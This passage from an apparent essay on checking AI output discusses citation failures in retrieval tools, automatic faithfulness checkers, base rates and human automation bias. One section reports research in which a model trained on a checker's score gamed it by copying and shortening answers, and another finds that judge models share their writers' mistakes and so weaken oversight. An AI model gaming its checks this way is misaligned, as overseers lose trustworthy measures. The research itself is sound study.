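Working links don't guarantee an accurate answer, though some vendors have advertised them as if they did. LexisNexis, which makes Lexis+ AI, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support what it said. On more than 200 legal questions, three commercial tools hallucinated 17 to 33 percent of the time, even though they searched curated legal databases. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65 percent of its answers accurate. The tools date from early 2024, and LexisNexis has since replaced the version tested.

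For newer models, the clearest separation of invented references from unsupported claims comes from Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*. They wrote 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had a model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. Every factual claim needed a citation, and an automatic judge fetched the full source where it could. (For programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions instead.)

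With web search, the average failure rate fell from 60.0 to 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 53.8 to 38.2 percent for GPT-5.2 in thinking mode. GPT-5.2 did not improve on legal cases, where its rate was 33.5 percent without search and 35.6 percent with it. The table shows results for the questions about research papers, as percentages of claims. A claim can fail in both ways.

| Model and setting | Reference wrong | Source does not support the claim | Either |
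|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | 28.1 | 73.8 | 75.3 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 52.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 29.6 |

Search removed most of the wrong references, but claims that went beyond their source remained common. One model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. Many papers exist mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from a link, so they may have been writing from an abstract or from memory. The rates are also high because Fan and colleagues chose difficult subjects. The judge agreed with human annotators on only 88 percent of verdicts about content.

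Far more people see Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, split the overviews into 98,020 claims, and had a model compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages. The model found no adequate support for 11.0 percent of the claims. For 7.0 percent, no cited page mentioned the claim; for 2.7 percent, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4 percent, the cited pages disagreed. One overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but its source said the mission would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

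The true rate is probably somewhat lower. The researchers could not read pages on Facebook, YouTube and similar sites. If those pages supported every disputed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. Weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them.

Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, studied the same product and found much worse results. On questions from SimpleQA, 91 percent of overviews answered correctly, but only 39 percent were both correct and fully supported. A third of all claims lacked support, three times the share that Xu and colleagues found. Webb's company, Oumi, sells tools for building such checkers, and Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble real searches. Much of the difference from Xu and colleagues' result may arise because Webb compared each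 claim only with the passages that the overview linked to, not with the rest of the page. Readers who click such a link see those passages, so the stricter figure may be closer to a hurried reader's experience.

Webb also compared answers to 158 questions before and after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Correct answers rose from 89 to 94 percent, while answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 percent. The sample is small, but it shows that a system can become more accurate while its answers become harder to check.

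Deep research reports did even worse. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right subject, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. Some of these failures may be artefacts of the test, which applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, though it may have been meant for only the last one.

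As the limit on search and fetch actions rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. A report based on more pages may also contain more detailed claims, which would lower the share.

Another possible cause is that deep research systems often divide the work among several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) compares this to a game of telephone and traces errors to the agent that introduced them. In two systems built on stronger models, the main fault of the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others, was attaching the wrong citation. So the evidence for a claim may be in the pool but not in the source that the citation links to.

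### Is the source reliable?

An answer can faithfully repeat a false source. The technology journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that he had made up. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article syndicated in the Miami Herald, reports that Google's overview repeated the post's claims the next day, naming him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and citing his victory.

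The broadcasters in the EBU study found assistants relying on unreliable or outdated sources. Perplexity and Gemini used satirical radio pieces as factual sources. ChatGPT and Copilot cited a Czech site that the Czech army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. A reader who opened that article would find the trial described there, and would catch the error only by noticing the date.

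On average, though, the choice of sources looks reasonable. Using website credibility ratings from 0 to 1, Xu and colleagues found a mean of 0.73 for the pages overviews cited and 0.61 for all first-page results. Social media and similar sites made up 14 percent of the citations but half of the ordinary results. The advantage disappears if one compares the overviews with only the top three results, which many users never get past, and about 40 percent of the cited pages had no rating. Xu and colleagues also found that the quality of the sources had little to do with how faithfully an overview reported them, so a reader who sees that a link leads to a good newspaper still has to check the claim.

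A cited page may have been written by a language model. If two cited pages agree, they may both be outputs of similar models, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) notes that earlier audits had not examined whether cited pages on politics, health or the environment were model-written.

### Was contrary evidence left out?

A list of citations shows only the sources the system kept, not the ones the search missed or the model didn't use. To find those, a reader has to search again, which means checking coverage against the whole web instead of a single document.

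A legal example shows how a wrong answer can pass the other checks. Asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI applied a standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* and cited a later case that describes that standard. The later case was real, and no court had overturned it. But the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, which the answer did not mention. Magesh and colleagues also report that the tool displayed a positive symbol beside the later case.

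Evidence against an answer sometimes appears on the same page. When a Toronto data analyst asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died, its AI overview replied that there were no credible reports of his death. According to the Miami Herald, an article directly below the overview had a headline about the mystery surrounding his death. A claim that no reports exist is especially weak when it comes from retrieval, because a search returns the same empty result whether it failed or there was nothing to find.

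None of these studies measured how often systems leave out contrary evidence. The nearest figure is from the EBU, whose journalists found that 14 percent of answers had significant problems with context because they lacked information or perspectives a non-expert would need. In one such answer, Gemini relied on two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy page to say how long Vladimir Putin had been president. All three pages omitted the constitutional changes in his favour that had made his long tenure possible. The category also includes answers that were too thin, so the figure is a poor measure of one-sidedness.

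### The case for retrieval and the case against

Retrieval usually reduces errors. It halved Opus 4.5's failures in *HalluHard*, and search also did better than memory in the OpenAI and FACTS results. A model's weights cannot contain last week's news, and a user often has no document to attach, so the realistic alternative to retrieval is an answer from memory.

A citation also lets the reader check the answer. If a system answers from memory and wrongly puts Artemis II in lunar orbit, its answer looks the same as a correct one. The overview that made this mistake linked to a page that contradicted it, so anyone who opened the link could have found the error in a minute. Even when a citation fails to support a claim, the reader learns that the claim needs another source.

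The objection is that readers trust citations before anyone has checked them. The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many as "ceremonial citations", which suggest thorough research but do not support the claims. One Perplexity answer listed 19 web addresses but referred to only three of them. The assistants in that study declined only 17 of 3,113 questions, so getting an answer did not mean the system had found good evidence. Magesh and colleagues write that citing a real case that does not support the claim may be more dangerous than citing an invented one, because a lawyer has to read and understand the case to notice the error.

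The *HalluHard* figures can be used to estimate how many errors get past a reader who checks only that each reference exists. This reader misses claims that fail even though their reference is correct. For Opus 4.5, such claims fall from 45.4 percent of all claims without search (84.0 minus 38.6) to 22.6 percent with it. For GPT-5.2, they hardly change, from 47.2 to 46.2 percent. Almost all the errors that search removed from GPT-5.2's answers were ones this reader would have caught anyway.

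So even this careless reader ended up with no more errors when the system used retrieval. Retrieval can still do harm if people rely on a cited answer when they would have doubted an uncited one, and that risk depends on how often they open the links. The case for retrieval is much stronger for readers who do open them.

### Making retrieved answers easier to check

Strictly, a retrieved answer is not input-checkable, because the user's input is a question that does not contain the evidence. If the system also provides the pages it used, the reader can check whether they support the answer, as with an attached document. The reader still has to look beyond those pages to judge whether they are reliable and whether the system missed relevant evidence. Several designs make retrieved answers easier to check.

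Verbatim quotations put the evidence next to the claim, so the reader can compare two sentences without searching a page. They help only if a program copies the words or compares them with the page, because a model that writes the quotation itself may alter it. The EBU examined 1,053 news answers with direct quotations and found significant errors in the quotations in 12 percent of them. In one, Perplexity softened a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks.

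Linking to a specific passage saves the reader from searching a long page. Google's overviews often link this way, and Onweller and colleagues mention a feature from Anthropic that records which characters of a document a citation refers to, though they did not test it. But a reader may see the supporting sentence and miss a correction two paragraphs later. For pages that change, such as forecasts and live news, the system would also need to keep a copy of what it read.

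When users approve a set of sources in advance, they judge reliability before the system answers, and one judgment can serve many questions. But the legal tools still misreported cases and missed the ones that mattered, even though their publishers had vetted the databases. A system limited to a narrower collection also answers fewer questions. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a library of some 90,000 expert guides and similar resources, refused to answer, or answered without proper citations, more than 60 percent of the questions that Magesh and colleagues asked.

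When the set of documents is small, the user can split the job in two. They first ask the system only to find documents about the pumping station. They then open the results, discard the poor ones, add any they know are missing, and ask for a summary of the five that remain, with page references. The summary is now an ordinary transformation of material the user has chosen, so they can do both a support check and a coverage check. Looking through the documents takes time, and the summary will still omit any relevant document that neither the user nor the search has found.

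## Automatic checkers of faithfulness

A council officer can check one summary by hand, but Vectara's ranking requires checking more than 7,000 summaries for every model it lists. At that scale, people use faithfulness checkers, which are programs (often language models) that judge whether a source supports a text.

### The main designs

Take two sentences from the passage on the Marl Quay flood barrier:

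> The barrier closed in nine minutes, against a target of twelve. Engineers expect the barrier to hold back any tide of up to four metres.

A model's summary reads:

> The barrier closed in nine minutes, and engineers expect it to hold back any tide.

The closing time is right, but the summary drops the four-metre limit, so a checker should reject it.

Many early checkers used entailment models, which take two texts and estimate the probability that one implies the other. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) traces how researchers adapted these models, which had learned from short texts, to whole documents. SummaC, a method from 2022, compared each sentence of a summary with each sentence of the source and combined the scores. In the barrier example, the summary omits five words from the closest source sentence, "of up to four metres". An entailment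 model should give the summary a low score for this omission, but may give it a high one because nearly all the other words match. Comparing single sentences can also cause false alarms. If the summary had kept the limit, it would be correct, but neither source sentence alone would imply all of it.

Other early checkers, such as QAGS (2020), generate questions about the summary, answer each one from both the summary and the source, and treat a mismatch as a sign of error. "How long did the barrier take to close?" gets "nine minutes" from both texts. "What do engineers expect the barrier to hold back?" gets "any tide" from the summary and "any tide of up to four metres" from the source, so whether the checker detects the error depends on how strictly it compares the answers. If it generates only the first question, it misses the error.

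Later tools such as FActScore and RAGAS split a text into single claims before checking it. The barrier sentence becomes "The barrier closed in nine minutes" and "Engineers expect the barrier to hold back any tide". A checker can accept the claim about the time and reject the one about tides, so a reviewer also knows where to look.

A general language model can also judge faithfulness. Atasoy and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash an article and a summary, and asked for a reason and the exact words the article did not support. For the barrier sentence, a good reply would quote "any tide" and explain that the report sets a limit.

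A judge's verdicts depend on its instructions. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, tested this on answers to general knowledge questions, which people had labelled for factual correctness. Judges told to look for anything that was not in a short reference answer tended to mark true additions as errors. For most combinations of judge and answering model, asking about factual correctness instead brought the verdicts closer to the human labels. A judge checking summaries, however, needs to be told to look for anything that is not in the source. A judge asked only whether a summary is accurate might accept the "2016" in the Goldsmith summary because it is true.

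*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes FaithJudge, which gives the judge other summaries of the same article in which annotators have marked the errors and the related source passages. One summary might say that the barrier "can withstand any tide", with a note about the four-metre limit, and this would help the judge find the same mistake in a new summary. The method works for a leaderboard that reuses its articles, but a user with a new report has no labelled summaries to supply.

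In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. Such a model might return 0.2 when asked whether the report supports the barrier sentence. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that these models hold the top five places on LLM-AggreFact, a public leaderboard for checkers. Decision models, language-model judges and small models trained specifically for checking have largely replaced the entailment and question-answering metrics.

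### How a score becomes a verdict

Vectara's checker, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), scores each summary from 0 to 1 and rejects any that score below 0.5. The barrier summary would add one to the summarizing model's count of hallucinated summaries if it scored 0.48, but not if it scored 0.52.

The published rate depends on the choice of threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would flag more bad summaries but also more good ones, so the rate would rise even though the summaries were the same. People using a checker on their own documents can set the threshold according to whether missing a bad summary or flagging a good one is worse for them.

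### How well checkers agree with experts

The usual measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported texts that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported texts that it rejects. Random guessing scores 50 percent.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, showed that checkers of that time handled difficult cases poorly. It collected 750 summaries by ten models, concentrating on articles where popular checkers had disagreed. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, marked the errors. The best checker, which split each summary into claims and had GPT-4o check them, scored 62 percent, and Vectara's HHEM-2.1 scored 55 percent. Ordinary summaries would be easier to check, but the errors the checkers missed were mostly clear ones. For nine of the 13 checkers, more than 70 percent of mistakes came from accepting a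 summary with a definite, unwanted hallucination.

FaithJudge raised the best result considerably. Using OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, it reached 84 percent on FaithBench, while the best method without labelled examples reached 69 percent. It caught 322 of 396 bad summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 good ones. (Tamber and colleagues left out borderline summaries, so their 84 percent isn't directly comparable with the 62 percent from Bao and colleagues.)

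The most recent results are on LLM-AggreFact and cover 29,320 human-labeled claims from 11 datasets. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson's own system scored 79.5 percent, level with the best single model on the leaderboard. The system combines two decision models with a general language model, and counts a contradiction only when two of them agree. Its scores ranged from 60 percent on a set of expert-curated questions to 91 percent on the easiest dataset.

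Progress on this benchmark has been slow. *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports a score of 75.9 percent for GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It also describes a checker with only a billion weights that scores 78.1 percent when trained to reason before giving a verdict, and 57.5 percent without the reasoning.

It is unclear whether splitting a text into claims makes checkers more accurate. Bao and colleagues found that it raised GPT-4o's score on FaithBench by 6 to 10 points. Tamber and colleagues found that GPT-4o averaged 77 percent across four datasets when it judged whole summaries, and 73 percent when the summaries were split into claims. Splitting helps locate errors, but it can remove context needed to judge a claim.

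A checker that agrees with people on one set of examples may do much worse on another. Kochelka and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro to tune their judge's instructions on 540 outputs they had labelled by hand. On those outputs, DeepSeek's agreement with the human labels was 0.56, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 108 outputs they had set aside, it fell to 0.35, while Kimi K3's stayed at 0.71. An organization choosing a checker should therefore test it on a sample of its own documents that nobody used for tuning.

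### How far annotators agree with one another

All these scores are calculated as if the human labels were correct, but the annotators often disagreed. Bao and colleagues report agreement of 0.75, again with 0 as chance, for telling faithful summaries from clearly bad ones, and 0.58 when questionable cases were included. In some batches, agreement was close to zero when annotators worked independently, before they discussed their disagreements. Annotators could also miss errors, even though most of them studied the subject professionally.

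Atasoy and colleagues had two people review cases from two older datasets in which the original label conflicted with the judgement of at least one of two language models. The two reviewers agreed with each other 88 percent of the time on one dataset and 83 percent on the other. When both models contradicted the original label, the final decision matched the models' judgement in 71 and 87 percent of cases. The reviewers could read the models' reasons, which may have swayed them, but the result suggests that some of a checker's apparent mistakes are errors in the labels.

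One cause is that annotators often give a single label to a whole summary. Under the strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found that human labels were often more like an average over the sentences, so a summary with two faithful sentences and one unfaithful one could be labelled faithful. They looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which five language models all flagged at least one sentence. When an annotator reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences across four benchmarks, 61 were unfaithful, so a checker that correctly rejected the summaries containing them would be marked wrong.

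Two of those benchmarks come from LLM-AggreFact, so label errors probably account for some of the 20 points that the best checkers lose there, though it is unclear how many. Most items in LLM-AggreFact are short, which leaves less room for averaging over sentences, although Zhang and colleagues found a similar tendency within single sentences.

On routine work with simple criteria, a model can agree with an expert more closely than ordinary annotators do. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compared a judge based on GPT-4o and the majority vote of three annotators with an expert auditor on 522 support cases. Each assessed whether the notes covered the customer's issue, recorded what the support agent had promised, and were true to the conversation. The GPT-4o judge matched the auditor better than the annotators did on almost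 every measure, and worked about 15 times faster.

### When false claims are rare

A checker with good accuracy can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a set of summaries contains 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false, and a checker catches 80 percent of false claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of true ones. It flags 16 of the 20 false claims and 98 of the 980 true ones, so 98 of its 114 flags are false alarms.

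Only 14 percent of the flags are right, because there are 49 times as many true claims as false ones. If *π* is the share of claims that are false, *s* the share of false claims that the checker catches and *f* the share of true claims that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

The table applies the same checker to writers of different quality.

| False claims per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | False claims missed |
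|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% | 40 |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | about 100 | 4% | 1 |

As the writer improves, the number of false alarms hardly changes, but a smaller share of the flags are correct. The rates in the example are realistic. FaithJudge caught 81 percent of bad summaries and wrongly flagged 13 percent of good ones. The two decision models that Hobbs and Hinson tested each caught about 67 percent of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 11 percent of supported ones. If 20 of 1,000 claims were false, either model would raise about 121 flags, about 13 of them correct, and miss about 7 false claims.

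The checker still saves time. If looking up a claim takes two minutes, checking all 1,000 takes 33 hours, while checking the 114 flagged claims takes less than four. One in seven flagged claims is false, compared with one in 50 of all claims. If the reviewer judges every flag correctly, the share of false claims falls from 2 percent to 0.4 percent. That rate may be acceptable for meeting notes, but four wrong doses in 1,000 would not be acceptable in medication instructions.

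Besides taking time to review, false alarms teach people to ignore the checker, according to Hobbs and Hinson, whose company makes the system they tested. They therefore require two models to agree before counting evidence against a claim. In a sample of 2,992 claims, their system wrongly flagged 2.7 percentage points fewer supported claims than its strictest model did alone, but it also caught 2.0 points fewer unsupported ones. These effects nearly cancel out in balanced accuracy. But when 20 claims in 1,000 are false, the change avoids about 26 false alarms per 1,000 claims, or about 66 for each additional error it misses. A reviewer of routine summaries would probably accept that trade, though a hospital pharmacist might not.

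### Leaderboards that depend on a checker

A leaderboard publishes the share of summaries that the checker flagged, which differs from the share that were wrong. If *q* is the true share of bad summaries, the published share is

*sq* + *f*(1 − *q*).

If a checker catches 80 percent of bad summaries and wrongly flags 10 percent of good ones, it would flag 10 percent of a perfect model's summaries. It would flag 11.4 percent for a model with 2 percent bad summaries and 12.8 percent for a model with 4 percent. A leaderboard based on this checker would give the last two models similar scores, even though one produces twice as many bad summaries as the other.

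Vectara's current checker must have a lower false-alarm rate than this on some models, since its lowest published rate at launch was 3.3 percent, which includes any false alarms. The false-alarm rate may differ between models, though. A model that stays close to the source's wording gives a checker less to misjudge than one that paraphrases freely, and may rank higher for that reason alone.

The choice of checker can change a model's published hallucination rate considerably. Tamber and colleagues used the FaithJudge method with three different judge models on the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash itself flagged 31 responses as hallucinated (6 percent), o3-mini flagged 52 (10 percent) and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71 (14 percent). The three judges ranked the evaluated models in mostly the same order, so rankings may be more trustworthy than the rates.

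Rankings can also be wrong. Compared with a ranking of ten models based on human labels for the difficult FaithBench articles, Vectara's earlier leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order, and FaithJudge put six in the wrong order. Small gaps on such a leaderboard are therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another.

### Omissions

All the designs described so far perform a support check, which tests whether the source supports what is in the output. None would detect that the barrier summary leaves out the failed generator.

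Fox and colleagues measured how well automatic judges detect omissions compared with added or altered facts. They used pairs of medical notes, one complete and one with a single planted error, and counted how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score. Guessing would score 0.5. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Rewording the instructions and taking votes didn't produce usable detection.

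Their remedy, checking the note against a list of the consultation's facts, helped only partly. The better of two versions flagged 37 percent of notes with an omission and 6 percent of complete notes. If 30 percent of notes omitted something important, about 22 percent of the notes it didn't flag would still have an omission. Passing the check is therefore only weak evidence that a note is complete. Neither version could handle a fact that was missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere in the note.

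Newer methods also start from the source. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) changes one fact in it and measures how much the summary's probability under a language model drops. For example, "One of its two backup generators failed to start" might become "Both backup generators started". The probability should drop sharply if the summary mentions the failure and hardly change if it doesn't. In a test of only 80 matched pairs, each with one fact that the summary covers and one that it omits, the method ranked the two facts correctly 76 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model.

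Checking a summary for omissions still requires deciding which facts matter. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for hospital records, trains a model to rank source sentences by importance, then has a language model check whether the summary covers the top 100. A user who has written a list of required facts can skip the ranking and have a checker look for each fact in the summary.

### Shared mistakes

If two models tend to make the same mistakes, one is a poor checker of the other. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. They began with an existing measure. Let *c*<sub>obs</sub> be the share of questions that two models either both get right or both get wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> the share expected if their mistakes were independent. The similarity is

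*k* = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>).

Two models that are each 90 percent accurate would match on 82 percent of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually match on 91 percent, *k* is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for whether the wrong answers are the same and the probability each model assigned to them.

They then asked nine models to judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after allowing for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers by its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those by Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama scored 51. Across 130 models, the more capable ones also made mistakes that were more alike. If that continues,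 checkers will share more of the writers' errors while those errors become harder for people to find.

It is less certain how far this applies to faithfulness, because the judges in this experiment relied on their own knowledge, while a faithfulness checker has the source in its context. The results are also correlations, and Goel and colleagues measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

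Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, comes closer to the task by asking nine models from seven families whether one sentence implies another. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r*, together they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that comes to 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong together. The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on every dataset. Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree about, so the panel might do better on clear cases.

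Choosing a checker from a different model family than the writer helps a little. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to validate labels for online shopping data, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By Kohli's formula, two judges from the same family count as 1.3 independent votes, and two from different families count as 1.5.

Conventional programs offer a more independent check because they don't share a language model's blind spots. A program can confirm that a quotation matches the source word for word, or that undoing a reversible edit restores the original exactly. But each program covers only one type of error. A comparison of numbers would catch a summary that changed a limit of four metres to five, but would miss one that omitted the limit. People are also more independent of one another than models are. For human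 annotators, Kohli's calculation gave 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset.

### Training on a checker's score

Developers also use checkers in training, rewarding a model when the checker finds its sentences supported. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) show that a model trained this way can score higher while giving worse answers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from supplied passages, using the share of supported sentences as the reward. That share rose from 87 to 99 percent, but the share of words copied from the passages also rose, from 39 to 73 percent, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. The model's answers included only 28 percent of the expected short answers, down from 46 percent.

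The reward pays for copying because copied sentences are almost always supported. Let *s*<sub>c</sub> be the share of copied sentences that the passages support, *s*<sub>a</sub> the share for sentences the model writes itself, and *ρ* the share of sentences that are copied. The reward is

*R* = *s*<sub>a</sub> + *ρ*(*s*<sub>c</sub> − *s*<sub>a</sub>).

In one set of human labels, 1.9 percent of the sentences that models copied and 12.2 percent of the sentences they wrote themselves were unsupported. At those rates, a model that copies nothing would score about 88 percent for faithfulness, and one that copies three quarters of its sentences would score about 96 percent, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable.

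Simple penalties made the model refuse more questions. Penalizing it for departing from its original behaviour held copying steady, but refusals rose from 6 to 15 percent. Penalizing copying directly made it decline 65 percent of the questions. In the barrier example, a model could earn full marks on a support check by copying only the sentence about the nine-minute closing time, leaving out the generator, the tide limit and everything else.

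Pham and colleagues changed the reward to count a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, the passages support it, and the checker would not accept it from the question alone. The last condition excludes empty statements such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The researchers also compared sentences with one another instead of giving every sentence in an answer the same credit. Across four models and five datasets, these changes cut the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38 percent and increased the number of supported sentences they wrote by 46 percent.

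The method has limits. The largest model had 9 billion parameters, a close paraphrase still counts as the model's own writing, and the trained models declined fewer questions even when the passages didn't contain the answer. Copying is also fine when a user wants quotations, which are easy to check.

Scores from the checker that supplied the reward would have improved under all of these training methods, including those that made the answers worse. Pham and colleagues therefore used other checkers and human annotators to measure the results. In answers to 250 questions, the annotators found that 33 percent of sentences were unsupported before the new training and 25 percent after it.

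## Whether people check, and what they catch

A person still has to review the flags an automatic checker raises, and many people read summaries with no checker at all. Premise 3, that people make the checks and the checks catch the errors, therefore depends heavily on human readers. They have to look at the source, notice the error, and keep their own judgement from being swayed by a fluent text that may be wrong.

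### How often people open the source

The largest body of data on whether people check comes from web search. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyses the browsing of 900 American adults who installed a tracking app. In March 2025 they made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI Overview. They clicked a link in the overview in 1 percent of visits to results pages with an overview, although 88 percent of the overviews cited three or more sources. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits when there was an overview and in 15 percent when there was none.

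Google dismissed the study's method as flawed and its searches as unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The comparison between 8 and 15 percent is weakened by differences between the searches that produced overviews and those that didn't. Overviews appeared for 53 percent of searches of ten words or more, but for only 8 percent of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a long question may want a fact, while someone who types a shop's name wants its website and will click on it whether or not there is an overview. Pew also recorded only the first three links in each overview, and collected the overviews some weeks after the searches, so it must have missed some clicks. But opening the source could be a common habit only if Pew missed most of them.

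People who don't click through to sources aren't necessarily careless. Many searches don't matter enough to check, and some people check by running another search. But a link can only help people catch an error if they follow it. The overview that described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon linked to a page that contradicted it, and at Pew's rate, people would have clicked any of its links in about one visit in a hundred.

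People may well open an attached document more often than a web link, since they already have the document and presumably have some use for the summary. Pew's data can't show whether this is true.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have much better reasons to check than someone idly searching the web, because they sign their filings, and a judge and an opponent will read them. An invented case is also among the easiest errors to find, because a lawyer can look up the name in a legal database without having to read anything else or interpret the law.

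Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that generative AI made up, typically citations of cases that don't exist. The table shows how the database has grown.

| Date | Decisions listed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) |
| April 2026 | more than 1,300 | heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* |
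| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill (2026) |

The total tripled in a little over nine months, an average of about five new decisions a day. American courts account for 1,492 of the 2,184.

Some of the growth probably reflects wider use of AI in legal work, and some may come from judges writing about the problem more often. The list includes people who represented themselves, and a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Nobody has counted all the filings that used AI, so we can't tell what share of them went unchecked. The database does record some two thousand instances of people failing to make a check that takes about a minute, in a setting where the failure becomes public.

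The database also contains only errors that someone discovered, often because an opponent or a judge looked up the case. It probably underrepresents real cases cited for points they don't support, which are harder to catch. When an opponent or a judge discovered an invented case, they had a reason to look for faults and did the check that the filing's author had not done.

### Missing an error with the evidence in view

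Readers who look at the source can still accept a wrong output if they trust the machine more than the evidence. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. The clearest measurement it cites is from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

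Twenty-seven radiologists each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard reporting scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed a new AI product had produced. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first 10 correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
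|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the mammogram the whole time. Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm, since right suggestions presumably helped people reach 80 percent. These percentages also shouldn't be applied to summaries, because rating a mammogram is much harder than comparing a date in a summary with a date in a report. The review raises the possibility that fluent, assured prose makes the bias worse, but the studies it covers had not tested this directly.

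Comparable figures for text are scarce, partly because many studies of real documents count only the errors that reviewers found, not the ones they missed. For example, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used a tool that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. The tool drafted 7,545 notes, and the physicians formally evaluated 356 of them (4.7 percent) for wrongly included material, omissions, hallucinations and bias. They may have read many more before signing them. An omission that a physician overlooked would not appear in the evaluations. To measure how many errors readers miss, a researcher has to know where the errors are, usually by planting them.

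### Why rare errors are easier to miss

The radiologists in Dratsch's study got a wrong suggestion in 30 percent of the later cases. Errors in a good model's summaries are much rarer, perhaps one claim in a hundred, and there are two reasons to expect people to miss a larger share of them.

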